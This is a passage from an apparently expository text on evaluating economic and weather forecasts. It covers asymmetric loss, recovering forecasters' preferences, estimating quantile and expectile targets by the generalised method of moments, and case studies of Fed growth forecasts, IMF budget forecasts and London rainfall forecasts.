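Now let the forecaster also make a genuine mistake, which adds $\beta$ to the average error:

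$$E\,e=\beta+(1-2\alpha)\,E\lvert e\rvert.$$

The evaluator can estimate the left-hand side but can't divide it between the two terms on the right, which cancel when $\beta=-(1-2\alpha)E\lvert e\rvert$. If the forecaster with $\alpha=0.4$ has a model that overestimates growth by 0.4 points, and the average miss is still 2 points, the average error is zero and the test does not detect the bias. Elliott and colleagues derive this trade-off for departures that shrink as the number of forecasts $T$ grows. Writing $1-2\alpha=a/\sqrt T$ and $\beta=b/\sqrt T$, they find that the test has no power along the line $b=-a\,E\lvert e\rvert$. With numbers matched to the survey, mistakes as large as 3.5 standard errors can go practically undetected. A rational forecaster with a strongly asymmetric loss can have a 90% chance of failing the test.

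They then tested rationality again with seven sets of instruments. Under symmetric loss, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed at the 5% level, depending on the set. When each forecaster could have its own $\alpha$, the number of failures fell to about what chance would produce for most sets. Most estimates of $\alpha$ lay between 0.3 and 0.5, so the asymmetry needed to explain the bias wasn't extreme. These results make asymmetric loss a plausible explanation but are far from proving it. They also warn that tests on such short individual records will miss a good deal of inefficiency.

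Another assumption in the package is that the forecast doesn't change the outcome. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show that when this assumption fails, a forecaster with ordinary squared-error loss may do best with a biased forecast. In a simplified version of their model, inflation will run 3 points above target if the central bank does nothing. The bank reads the staff forecast of the gap and lowers inflation by some multiple of that forecast. The staff expect the multiple to be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecast of 2 would be right on average, because the bank would then lower inflation by an average of 1 point. But a higher forecast also makes the bank's response larger and so harder to predict. Leaving aside other sources of error, the mean squared error is 1.00 for a forecast of 2 and 0.90 for a forecast of 1.8, which is the best available.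 Inflation then averages 2.1 points above target, so the staff's forecast is deliberately 0.3 points too low on average.

The Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook inflation forecasts have been biased for long stretches, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. The fitted slope of outcomes on forecasts was near 1 in the late 1980s and had turned negative by the mid-2000s. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer feedback as one mechanism that fits these facts, without claiming it is the only one.

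### Can an observer recover the loss function?

Two papers seem to conflict on whether an observer can work out a rational forecaster's loss function from its choices. In *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012) prove that an observer can recover almost any continuous loss. Schmidt and colleagues call it futile to look for the shape of the loss, and they estimate only the functional.

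Doubling every penalty, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, never changes which forecast is best, so Lieli and Stinchcombe treat losses that differ only in these ways as the same. They also assume that a forecaster who is certain of an outcome will report it, and that the observer sees the forecaster's whole predictive distribution on every occasion, not just the point forecast. If those distributions vary enough, the forecasts determine the loss, except for a set of losses that is very small in a precise mathematical sense.

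Unfortunately, this small set includes some of the most widely used losses. In one of the paper's examples, three possible outcomes sit at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The penalty for confusing the middle outcome with the top one is then twice the penalty for confusing it with the bottom one. If the positions change to 0, 3 and 4, it is only a third as large. But the best forecast is a median in both cases, and moving the positions without changing their order doesn't change which outcome is the median. The two losses lead to the same forecast for every possible belief, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

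In general, the observer has too few equations to work out the penalties. Three outcomes give six penalties for wrong forecasts, and since only their ratios matter, the observer has five numbers to find. To find them, the observer looks for beliefs that leave the forecaster indifferent between two forecasts, each of which gives an equation. Under distance penalties, a forecaster who gives the lowest and highest outcomes equal chances and rules out the middle one is indifferent between all three forecasts at once. This coincidence leaves only four independent equations. The same shortfall occurs for every quantile and for outcomes on a continuous scale, where it corresponds to the freedom to stretch the scale that the piecewise linear scores for quantiles already have.

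Schmidt and colleagues point out that the mean is the best forecast under every Bregman loss, so forecasts of the mean can't show which one the forecaster is minimising. Squared error is a Bregman loss, yet it is recoverable under Lieli and Stinchcombe's theorem because they only let a forecaster report outcomes that it considers possible. Suppose a forecaster knows that the outcome will be either 1 or 3 and must report one of those two numbers. Under squared error, it should report 3 once the probability of 3 reaches 50%. Under the Bregman loss that economists use for volatility, $y/x-\log(y/x)-1$, the loss is 0.90 for wrongly reporting 1 and 0.43 for wrongly reporting 3, so it should report 3 once the probability of 3 reaches 32%. Forced choices like this therefore reveal which loss the forecaster is minimising. If it may report any number between 1 and 3, it reports the mean under both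 losses, so the forecasts are the same.

Lieli and Stinchcombe give a similar example, a family of losses with one for each positive value of a parameter. Every loss in the family has the same best report, $E\,Y^2/E\,Y$, whenever the forecaster may choose from an interval of possible outcomes. Reports can reveal the parameter only when the forecaster's beliefs have gaps that restrict the available reports.

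Forecasts of growth or rainfall rarely come with such restrictions, and evaluators rarely see the predictive distributions behind them. The theorem also requires beliefs arbitrarily close to certainty at every point on the scale, so that the forecasts cover the whole scale whatever the loss. So for ordinary records, Schmidt and colleagues have the better practical advice. The functional is enough to interpret a forecast, but it leaves part of the forecaster's preferences unknown. A client who knows that a builder reports medians still doesn't know whether the builder would rather have ten misses of one week or one miss of ten weeks.

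### Beliefs that hide the target

Sometimes a forecasting record can't reveal which functional the forecaster is reporting. If every belief in the record is symmetric, the mean and median are equal, so even a thousand forecasts can't show which one the forecaster meant to give. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs some forecasts based on skewed beliefs.

Bell-curve beliefs hide more than this. In one of Schmidt and colleagues' simulations, the forecaster always reports a number a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. For a bell curve this is the 0.401-quantile. It is also an expectile. In units of the standard deviation, the average amount by which the outcome exceeds the report is 0.536, counting zero when it doesn't, and the average amount by which it falls short is 0.286. The expectile level is therefore

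$$\tau=\frac{0.286}{0.286+0.536}=0.348.$$

(The paper prints 0.3508, but its own definition gives 0.348.) The two descriptions fit equally well because changing the centre or width of a bell curve moves both summaries together. The same is true of any family of beliefs that differ only in location and scale.

As long as the builder's beliefs about a job's log-duration have a standard deviation of 1, the mean duration is the 0.69-quantile, whether the median is 10 weeks or 50, so a client can't tell which of the two the builder is reporting. A change in the shape of the distribution can separate them. If the builder takes on a more predictable kind of job, with a median of 10 weeks and a log-standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is 11.3 weeks and the 0.69-quantile is 12.8.

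A simple bias can also look like a deliberate choice of target. Suppose two forecasters share the belief that the outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one reports the 0.401-quantile and the other subtracts half a point from the mean out of habit, they give the same number. Their forecasts differ once the standard deviation changes. The quantile forecaster goes a full point below the mean if it rises to 4 and a quarter of a point below if it falls to 1, while the habitual forecaster still subtracts half a point. The table shows how often the outcome should fall below each forecast.

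| Standard deviation of the belief | Reports the 0.401-quantile | Subtracts 0.5 from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 45% |

Even so, telling them apart requires about 90 independent forecasts at a standard deviation of 1 and another 90 at 4, enough for the gap between 31% and 45% to reach two standard errors.

Patton and Timmermann (2005) prove general versions of both patterns in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*. If only the centre of the distribution moves, and the loss depends only on the error, the best forecast is the mean plus a constant, whatever the shape of the loss. If the spread changes too, the best forecast is the mean plus a constant number of standard deviations, which is always the same quantile, provided that the ratios between losses stay the same when all errors grow by the same factor. The losses for quantiles and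 expectiles meet this condition, but *linex* loss, which rises exponentially on one side and roughly linearly on the other, doesn't. If the forecaster's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the best forecast under linex loss differs from the mean by an amount proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the gap. A change in spread can therefore help to distinguish a habit of adding a fixed amount to the mean from a quantile forecast, and either of them from a forecast made under linex loss.

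A real forecasting record doesn't always reveal what the forecaster was estimating. Patton and Timmermann found that the Survey of Professional Forecasters' median inflation forecast was too high by an average of 0.35 percentage points over 84 quarters from 1983 to 2003, far more than chance would explain. But they found no sign that the spread of the errors changed over time, and no significant correlation between successive errors. A forecaster who minded forecasting too low more than too high would leave such a record, and so would one who simply added a third of a point to every forecast.

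### What yes-or-no decisions reveal

When the forecast is a bare yes or no, there is less to recover, and the algebra is short. Write $\ell(\text{forecast},\text{outcome})$ for the loss, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let correct calls cost nothing. A forecaster who thinks the event has probability $p$ expects to lose $(1-p)\,\ell(1,0)$ by saying yes and $p\,\ell(0,1)$ by saying no. Yes is the better answer when

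$$p\,\ell(0,1)\ge(1-p)\,\ell(1,0),$$

which rearranges to

$$p\ge c=\frac{\ell(1,0)}{\ell(1,0)+\ell(0,1)}.$$

The probability cutoff for saying yes is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Lieli and Stinchcombe put the cost of a miss in the numerator, which appears to be a slip, since it would make a forecaster more concerned about misses less willing to say yes. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has a task in which a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 500. The cutoff there is correctly 1/6, whereas the reversed ratio would give 5/6.

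The cutoff is all that the decisions can reveal. Costs of 1 and 5 give the same cutoff as 100 and 500, so the record shows how the forecaster trades one mistake against the other but not how much it minds either. Allowing correct calls to have costs of their own doesn't help. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that all four costs still collapse into a single number,

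$$c=\frac{\ell(1,0)-\ell(0,0)}{\ell(1,0)-\ell(0,0)+\ell(0,1)-\ell(1,1)}.$$

An observer finds the cutoff by watching where the answers switch. Laidlaw and Russell use the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose the doctor treats everyone whose probability of having one is 20% or more and nobody whose probability is 12% or less. The cutoff is somewhere in between, so the doctor counts a missed heart attack as between 4 and 7.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. More patients with probabilities between 12% and 20% would narrow the range, but patients who are certainly ill or certainly well would add nothing, because every doctor would make the same decisions about them. Doubling the share of cases that fall near the cutoff halves the number of decisions needed for a given precision.

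This example assumes that the observer knows each patient's probability as well as the doctor does. Without that knowledge the observer can still find limits, as Lieli and Stinchcombe show. Suppose the forecaster says yes on a share $Q$ of occasions and the event happens on a share $p$. If the forecaster's probabilities are accurate, the event happens at least a share $c$ of the time after a yes, so $p\ge cQ$. After a no it happens at most a share $c$ of the time, so $p\le Q+c(1-Q)$. Together these give

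$$\frac{p-Q}{1-Q}\le c\le\frac{p}{Q}.$$

If it rains on 20% of days and the forecaster predicts rain on 50% of them, the cutoff probability for predicting rain can't be above 40%, so the forecaster must think missing rain is at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Comparing summer with winter, or any other groups of days the observer can tell apart, may tighten these limits.

This conclusion also depends on the assumption about beliefs. A forecaster with a cutoff of 50% who exaggerates the chance of rain could produce the same record. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out the conditions under which the decisions of doctors, judges and managers reveal systematic mistakes in prediction.

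### Can any forecast be excused?

If an unusual loss can explain a bias, a sceptic may reasonably object that some loss can explain anything. Any number strictly inside the range of a continuous belief is one of its quantiles, so it is the best report for some ratio of the penalties for guessing too high and too low. Suppose the builder has the same belief about how long two renovations will take, but quotes 3.7 weeks for the first and 36 for the second, which are the 0.16 and 0.9 quantiles of that belief. Both quotes could be defended by claiming that a week too high was 5.3 times as bad as a week too low on the first job, and that a week too low was nine times as bad as a week too high on the second. If the penalties may change freely from one forecast to the next, no quote inside the range of the builder's belief could count as a mistake.

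The remedy is to limit the possible targets before looking at the record, for example to quantiles whose level stays the same throughout. That leaves one unknown number, the level, while the record has to satisfy many conditions. If a shop's forecasts are all 0.5-quantiles, sales should fall below them half the time after both busy and slow months. Suppose sales actually fall below the forecasts 70% of the time after busy months and 30% of the time after slow ones, and the two kinds of month are equally common. The overall share is 50%, as it would be for a good median forecaster, but no single level fits both kinds of month. The forecaster expects recent sales to continue more than they do, and no fixed ratio of costs can explain this pattern.

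Elliott and colleagues argue that asymmetric loss can't justify arbitrary inefficiency because each instrument yields its own estimate of the asymmetry, and these estimates should agree, apart from sampling error, if the forecaster used its information well. The argument needs occasions that differ in some way known in advance. Patton and Timmermann note that if the data are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, there is only one condition to meet, and a single free parameter will always meet it.

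Evaluators also have some latitude, because they choose the instruments. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) cites work showing that the results of rationality tests are sensitive to that choice. Fixing the instruments and the family of targets in advance prevents an evaluator from trying different sets of instruments until one gives the desired result.

New data provide a stricter test of what a forecaster is estimating. If the first ten years suggest that the forecaster reports the 0.6-quantile, about 60% of outcomes in the following years should fall below the forecasts, in both good and bad economic times. If they don't, one explanation is that the relative harm of forecasting too high or too low depends on the state of the economy. That could well be true, but it is a new hypothesis with more free parameters, and it must be tested on other new data.

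Inferred losses are also more believable if they make sense for the forecaster. Elliott and colleagues used the Livingston survey, another survey of US economists, because it lists where each forecaster works. The estimates for academics, who have little reason to fear one kind of error more than the other, were closer to symmetry than those for bankers and industry economists. A joint test of rationality and symmetric loss was rejected at the 10% level for none of the 6 academics, 1 of the 12 industry economists and 6 of the 15 bankers. With only 33 people, this is only suggestive, and Elliott and colleagues call for data on the actual losses from forecast errors.

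These tests can't detect a forecaster who subtracts half a point out of habit when the spread of outcomes never changes. Apart from their average, the forecaster's errors are unpredictable, and another year of forecasts will show the same pattern. To find out whether the half point is a mistake, the evaluator would have to ask for the forecaster's probabilities, or change the penalties for errors and see whether the forecasts change.

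## Estimating a quantile or expectile target from past forecasts

If an evaluator assumes that a forecaster's beliefs were accurate and that it always reported the same quantile, they can estimate the level of that quantile as the share of outcomes that were at or below their forecasts.

Suppose a shop forecast its coat sales in each of 200 weeks, and sales were at or below the forecast in 140 of them. The estimated level is 0.70. If the weeks are independent, its standard error is

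$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}}=0.032,$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.76 and excludes the median. A shop that deliberately forecasts the 0.7-quantile treats a lost sale as 2.3 times as bad as an unsold coat.

An overall share of 0.70 can hide two different levels, though. Suppose the evaluator separates the 100 weeks with the highest forecasts from the 100 with the lowest. Sales were at or below the forecast in 85 of the high-forecast weeks but only 55 of the low-forecast weeks. If the shop used one level throughout, the difference between the two shares would have a standard error of

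$$\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3\times\left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)}=0.065.$$

The actual difference, 0.30, is 4.6 times its standard error. Squaring that ratio gives a chi-squared statistic of 21.4 on one degree of freedom, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84, so no single quantile explains the record. The shop may target a higher quantile when it expects a busy week, or it may just be too optimistic about those weeks.

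The evaluator must split the record by something the forecaster knew in advance, such as the forecast itself, because selecting cases by outcome makes even good forecasts look biased. Chang, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, sorted the Fed staff's growth forecasts by how the economy turned out. One quarter ahead, the staff overpredicted growth more than 75% of the time when it came in below trend, and underpredicted it about 60% of the time when it came in above trend. But growth is often weak because something unforeseen went wrong, so even a good forecaster tends to overpredict in weak quarters. If the foreseeable and unforeseeable parts of growth are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a perfect median forecaster overpredicts in 75% of below-trend quarters and underpredicts in 75% of above-trend quarters. Only the gap between Chang's two figures suggests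 that the staff's target was above the median. If the two kinds of quarter were equally common, the staff overpredicted growth about 58% of the time overall.

For an expectile, the evaluator adds up the misses instead of counting them. Rearranging the expectile's defining condition gives

$$\tau=\frac{E\max(x-Y,0)}{E\lvert x-Y\rvert},$$

the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high. If the shop's forecasts were too high by 600 coats in total and too low by 400, its expectile level is 0.60. The same record therefore gives a level of 0.70 if the shop reports quantiles and 0.60 if it reports expectiles, and neither calculation shows which it does.

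### From counting to the method of moments

Economists extend these calculations to more complicated targets with the *generalised method of moments*, which Hansen set out in 1982. The evaluator first chooses a family of targets, which determines the identification function $V$, such as $\mathbf 1(x\ge y)-\tau$ for the $\tau$-quantile. If the forecaster reported that quantile and used its information well, nothing known in advance helps to predict on which side of the forecast the outcome will fall, so $V$ averages zero even when multiplied by any instrument $w$. Each instrument gives one *moment condition*, $E[Vw]=0$.

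In the shop's case, let one instrument equal 1 in high-forecast weeks and 0 in the others, and let another do the reverse. The two sample averages are

$$\tfrac12(0.85-\tau)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(0.55-\tau).$$

No value of $\tau$ makes both zero, so the evaluator looks for the value that brings them as close to zero as possible. In general, with $T$ forecasts and unknown parameters $\theta$, the estimate minimises

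$$g_T(\theta)'\,M\,g_T(\theta),\qquad g_T(\theta)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_\theta(x_t,y_t)\,w_t,$$

where $M$ is a matrix of weights. Equal weights give the shop a level of 0.70. The standard procedure then estimates again, this time using the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the conditions as weights, so that more precisely measured conditions count for more. High-forecast weeks landed on the same side of the forecast more consistently, so they gain weight and the estimate rises to 0.74.

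The evaluator then checks whether the remaining misfit is too large to be chance, using the statistic

$$J=T\,g_T(\hat\theta)'\,\Sigma^{-1}g_T(\hat\theta).$$

If some value of $\theta$ satisfies all the conditions, $J$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of instruments minus the number of parameters. The shop's record has two instruments and one parameter, so there is one degree of freedom, and $J$ is 21.4, the same as in the simple comparison of shares. With a single instrument, some level would fit perfectly, leaving nothing to test. Economists call the test based on $J$ the *test of overidentifying restrictions* because it uses the conditions left over after estimation.

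The covariance matrix has to allow for errors that are related over time. Patton and Timmermann point out that even optimal forecasts can have such errors when they are made several periods ahead. If a firm forecasts sales a year ahead every quarter, an unexpected recession affects every forecast the firm has already made for the coming year, so several misses in a row may have a single cause.

A large $J$ shows that no target in the chosen family fits, assuming the forecaster had the information in the instruments. A small $J$ is weaker evidence that one does, because a bad forecast can satisfy any finite list of conditions. Adding instruments makes the test more demanding in large samples but can make it unreliable in small ones.

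### Cautious budget forecasts

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, used this method to find out which loss function would make a series of forecasts rational, even when the evaluator can't see the forecasting model. Their loss family is

$$L(x,y)=\big[\alpha+(1-2\alpha)\,\mathbf 1(y<x)\big]\,\lvert y-x\rvert^{p}.$$

This is the usual score for the $\alpha$-quantile when $p=1$ and the score for the $\alpha$-expectile when $p=2$. The evaluator chooses $p$ and estimates only $\alpha$. The estimate has an explicit formula because $\alpha$ enters the moment conditions linearly. When the only instrument is a constant, the formula reduces for $p=1$ to the share of outcomes below the forecast, and for $p=2$ to the share of total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high.

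In their 2002 working paper *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann assume that the forecaster estimates the coefficients of a linear model by minimising the same loss. The evaluator then needs to know only some of the variables in that model. The paper also shows that in large samples the error in the forecaster's coefficients doesn't add to the standard error of $\alpha$, because the coefficients and $\alpha$ solve the same equation.

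The working paper applies the method to forecasts of government budget balances in the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. The IMF series run from 1976 to 1995, with 20 forecasts for each country. In 15 or 17 of the 20 years, the current-year balance for Italy, Japan, the UK and the US turned out better than the IMF had forecast, so the simplest quantile estimates for these countries are 0.25 or 0.15. The estimate for France is 0.50. Canada's is 0.65, which means the IMF was usually too optimistic about Canada.

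Elliott and colleagues tested IMF forecasts for seven countries and OECD forecasts for four, at two horizons and with four sets of instruments, for a total of 88 combinations. Assuming symmetric absolute loss, they rejected rationality at the 5% level in 36 of them. When they estimated $\alpha$ instead, they could test only 66 combinations, because one instrument set contains only a constant, which is used up in estimating $\alpha$. They rejected rationality in seven of those. Squared loss gave similar results, with 40 rejections under symmetry and seven when $\alpha$ was estimated.

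This drop is weaker evidence of asymmetric loss than it seems, because a free parameter makes rejection harder whether or not the forecaster's loss is really asymmetric, and 20-year records give the test little power to find other faults. The usual large-sample approximation also exaggerates the evidence against symmetry. For a country with 15 favourable surprises in 20 years, it gives a p-value of about 0.01, while an exact calculation with a fair coin gives 0.04. For 17 in 20, the exact p-value is 0.003, which is still strong evidence. But the seven countries shared booms and recessions, so their records aren't independent.

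The estimates also don't show why the IMF was pessimistic. Elliott and colleagues suggest that it minded underpredicting deficits more than overpredicting them, which is plausible for an organisation whose forecasts are politically sensitive. But the same record could arise if forecasts of large deficits lead finance ministers to cut spending, which makes the deficits smaller than forecast.

In an earlier study of these data, Artis and Marcellino estimated the asymmetry first and then tested efficiency as if that estimate were exact. They rejected efficiency for the IMF's forecasts of France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the US. Elliott and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in $\alpha$ and found clear evidence against rational forecasts with asymmetric squared loss only for the UK and, to some extent, France. Because there are so few observations, which countries' forecasts pass depends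 on how the test treats this one estimated parameter.

### A loss that changes with the economy

The IMF analysis assumes that the balance of costs never changes. In *Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss*, Patton and Timmermann (2007) relax this assumption by letting the loss depend on the state of the economy as well as on the error. They use the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast, which they had earlier called the *generalised forecast error*. Under mild conditions, when the forecast is optimal, this slope averages zero and is uncorrelated with everything the forecaster knew. It can therefore replace $V$ in the moment conditions, whatever the shape of the loss.

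The loss function fitted to the Fed staff's growth forecasts was a quadratic spline, a curve made from pieces of parabolas, joined here at three points. Its six parameters let the shape change with the growth rate, and the fitted loss was much more asymmetric in recessions than in times of high growth.

This flexibility requires a lot of data. Patton and Timmermann, quoted by Schmidt and colleagues, warned that the test seems to need at least 1,000 observations (250 years of quarterly data) before its rate of false rejections comes close to the intended one.

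Schmidt and colleagues also object that the loss depends on realised growth, which the forecaster doesn't yet know. In a simple version of the spline, the best forecast looks like an expectile whose level depends on the outcome, and nobody can follow an instruction to report a higher expectile if growth turns out to be high. The loss is sensible, since a mistake may well do more harm in a recession. But like Gneiting's weights, penalties that depend on the outcome change the target, so a reader can no longer tell from the fitted parameters which quantile or expectile of the forecaster's belief the forecast represents.

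### Letting the quantile level vary

Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate the functional directly, since many different losses lead to the same one. They let the level depend on a *state variable* $s$, which must be something the forecaster knew when making the forecast. In their main model the level is

$$m(s,\theta)=\Phi(\theta_0+\theta_1 s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and keeps the level between 0 and 1. If $\theta_1$ is zero, the level is constant. Other versions let the level jump at a breakpoint or follow a cycle, such as the seasons. The usual large-sample theory doesn't cover an estimated breakpoint, so it is better to fix one in advance, for example at a known change of policy.

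For quantiles the moment conditions are

$$E\big[(\mathbf 1(Y\le X)-m(S,\theta))\,W\big]=0,$$

and for expectiles they are

$$E\big[\lvert\mathbf 1(Y\le X)-m(S,\theta)\rvert\,(X-Y)\,W\big]=0.$$

The default state variable is the forecast itself, which every evaluator has. The usual instruments are a constant, the latest outcome available to the forecaster, and the forecast. With three instruments and two parameters, the $J$ test has one degree of freedom. The evaluator can also test whether the level changes at all by testing whether $\theta_1$ is zero.

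Schmidt and colleagues simulated 2,000 series for each setting and ran every test at the 10% level. Each value in a series is half the previous one plus a normally distributed shock whose typical size varies over time. When the forecaster reported a constant 0.401-quantile, the quantile tests rejected optimality at about the intended 10% rate, but the spline test rejected it too often at every sample size.

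They checked power by simulating a forecaster who ignores the latest value and reports a quarter of the one before it. This is the correct mean for someone whose information is one period old. A good test should accept the forecast when the instruments are also one period old and reject it when they include the latest value. The expectile tests did this better than the spline test, which didn't reliably detect the stale information. Letting the level vary reduced power only modestly compared with assuming a constant level.

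In another set of simulations, the forecaster's quantile level depended on the latest value in one of three ways. It rose smoothly with that value, jumped from 0.54 to 0.73 when that value crossed zero, or cycled between 0.34 and 0.73. The table shows how often the test rejected a wrong rule. The test's instruments were a constant, the latest value and the forecast, except in the last column, where the value before the latest one replaced the forecast.

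| Forecaster's rule | Rule the evaluator fits | 100 forecasts | 250 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts | 1,000, without the forecast as an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | Jump | 23% | 42% | 86% | 12% |
| Smooth rise | Cycle | 36% | 87% | 100% | 13% |
| Jump | Smooth rise | 28% | 52% | 96% | 10% |
| Jump | Cycle | 8% | 15% | 44% | 10% |
| Cycle | Smooth rise | 65% | 96% | 100% | 10% |
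| Cycle | Jump | 30% | 58% | 99% | 10% |

When the evaluator fitted the right rule and used the forecast as an instrument, the test rejected that rule between 7% and 11% of the time, close to the intended 10%. Without the forecast as an instrument, the test rejected wrong rules hardly more often than right ones, even with 1,000 observations.

Two parameters can satisfy the conditions for the constant and the latest value even if the rule is wrong. In this series, the value before the latest is on average about half the latest one, so its condition then holds almost automatically. The forecast is a more complicated function of the latest value because it includes the quantile the forecaster actually chose, so it can be used to distinguish between a smooth rise, a jump and a cycle. A new instrument helps only if it is related to the particular mistake the evaluator is looking for.

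### The Fed's growth forecasts

Schmidt and colleagues applied the method to the Fed staff's forecasts of US growth for 176 quarters from 1969 to 2012. For each quarter, they took one forecast made around the middle of the previous quarter and another made near the end of that previous quarter.

The late forecasts are consistent with a constant quantile ($J$ test p-value 0.30), with an estimated level of 0.59 and a standard error of 0.04. A test of whether the level is one-half gives a p-value of 0.02, so reading these forecasts as medians would probably overstate growth somewhat. The rough calculation from Chang's figures gave nearly the same share, about 58%.

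For the earlier forecasts, the p-value for a constant quantile is 0.07. Schmidt and colleagues call that hypothesis untenable, which is rather strong for a result that wouldn't pass at the usual 5% level. The test of whether the level changes with the forecast is clearer, with a p-value of 0.01. The estimated rule is

$$m(x)=\Phi(-0.10+0.11x),$$

where $x$ is the growth forecast in per cent. The level is 0.37 for a forecast of −2%, 0.46 for zero, 0.59 for 3% and 0.71 for 6%. This rule passes the $J$ test comfortably, with a p-value of 0.49. The evidence comes mainly from periods of high expected growth, since for most negative forecasts the confidence band includes the median. Patton and Timmermann's spline, by contrast, had found the strongest asymmetry in recessions. The two analyses use different state variables, and the choice matters. When Schmidt and colleagues used past growth instead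 of the forecast as the state variable, their test rejected optimality at the 5% level.

A moving quantile may be the staff's actual target, perhaps because they mind missing a boom more than missing a slump. But simple exaggeration leads to exactly the same formula. Suppose the staff's information implies a bell curve for growth with mean $\mu$ and a constant standard deviation $\sigma$, and they try to report the mean but exaggerate its distance from some central value $c$ by a factor $k$:

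$$x=c+k(\mu-c).$$

Then $x-\mu=(1-1/k)(x-c)$, and the probability that growth comes in at or below the forecast is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-1/k)(x-c)}{\sigma}\right).$$

The expression inside $\Phi$ is linear in $x$, as in the fitted rule. The estimates imply a central value of 0.9%, and if $\sigma$ were 3 percentage points, $k$ would be about 1.5. A staff that reports higher quantiles in good times would then fit the data exactly as well as one that overstates by about half how far its forecasts are from 0.9%.

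Schmidt and colleagues mention overreaction to news as an explanation, along with preferences that depend on the outlook and a tendency to underestimate how strongly policy will pull growth back towards its trend. If the staff preferred to err on the high side in good times, they would presumably still prefer it a few weeks later, yet the late forecasts show no clear sign of a changing level. Overreaction to early, incomplete data fits this better, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because failing to reject a constant level for the late forecasts doesn't prove that the level was constant.

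### Rainfall in London

Schmidt and colleagues examined a much longer record of daily rainfall forecasts for London from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the leading weather models. The forecasts were made 24 hours ahead and cover 2,192 days from July 2011 to June 2017.

They used expectiles, because on many days it doesn't rain at all and the lump of probability at zero causes trouble for quantiles. They treated a forecast of no rain as the lowest possible expectile and estimated the level only for positive forecasts. A constant level failed decisively, with a p-value below $10^{-8}$. The rule

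$$m(x)=\Phi(-0.27+0.08x),$$

with $x$ in millimetres, passed with a p-value of 0.74. It gives an expectile level of 0.42 for a forecast of 1 mm, 0.55 for 5 mm, 0.70 for 10 mm and 0.91 for 20 mm. The level reaches 0.5, where the expectile is the mean, at 3.4 mm. Above that, the model's forecasts are higher than the average rainfall that actually follows them, increasingly so as the forecast rises. Schmidt and colleagues advise broadcasters in London not to exaggerate extreme forecasts any further.

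The previous day's rainfall total isn't complete when the model run starts, so the main analysis uses the total from the day before that as an instrument. In this case the choice made little difference.

A computer model has no feelings about missing a storm, but the people who tune it might. The public pays most attention to forecasts of extreme weather, which may encourage developers to make sure the model doesn't miss it. Another possible cause is the belief, which Schmidt and colleagues attribute to some geoscientists, that forecasts should vary as much as the weather does. Correct means can't do that, because

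$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid\mathcal F])+E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\mathcal F)],$$

and the last term is positive whenever the weather is uncertain. If the available information explains 64% of the variance in rainfall, the means have only 0.8 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Developers who want the two to match have to stretch the forecasts by a quarter, which makes high ones too high and low ones too low.

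The model may also have no target. A single run simulates one way the weather could develop. If each run were like a random draw from the possibilities, the forecasts would vary as much as real rainfall, and an unusually wet forecast would usually be followed by less rain than it predicted. An estimated expectile level would still describe how to read the forecast, even though nobody chose that level.

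### When the estimates mislead

Most forecasting records are much shorter than London's. With 20 independent forecasts, the standard error of a quantile level near one-half is 0.11, so an evaluator can't distinguish a median from a 0.65-quantile. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes about 280 forecasts, or 70 years of quarterly ones. Simulations in the 2002 working paper by Elliott and colleagues show that tests of $\alpha$ become less accurate in small samples when the true value is far from one-half, the strongly asymmetric case that is most interesting, and when the evaluator adds instruments.

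Data revisions can shift the estimate even in a long record. Suppose a forecaster reports the median of the first published growth figure, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If statisticians later revise the growth figures up by 0.3 points on average, 44% of revised outcomes will be at or below the forecasts, and an evaluator using the revised data will conclude that the forecaster is slightly pessimistic. Schmidt and colleagues used the first release in their analysis of the Fed and got similar results with later versions of the data.

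Instruments that change very slowly cause a different problem. A government's debt may rise for 20 years and then level off, so 80 quarterly observations contain little independent variation, and the usual critical values for $J$ can be wrong. FORRT's *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a 2020 study by Demetrescu and colleagues that re-examined the apparent caution of the European Commission's economic forecasts, taking this problem into account. The study largely confirmed the earlier conclusions but estimated the Commission's preferences to be closer to symmetric.

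A target can also change partway through the record. Capistrán Carmona (2005) found that the Fed underpredicted inflation before Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979 and overpredicted it afterwards. Opposite biases can cancel out when the share is computed over the whole record. Capistrán Carmona estimated the loss separately for each period. Before Volcker, the Fed appeared to consider inflation below its implicit target worse than inflation above it, and afterwards the opposite. The forecasts appeared rational once these asymmetries were included.

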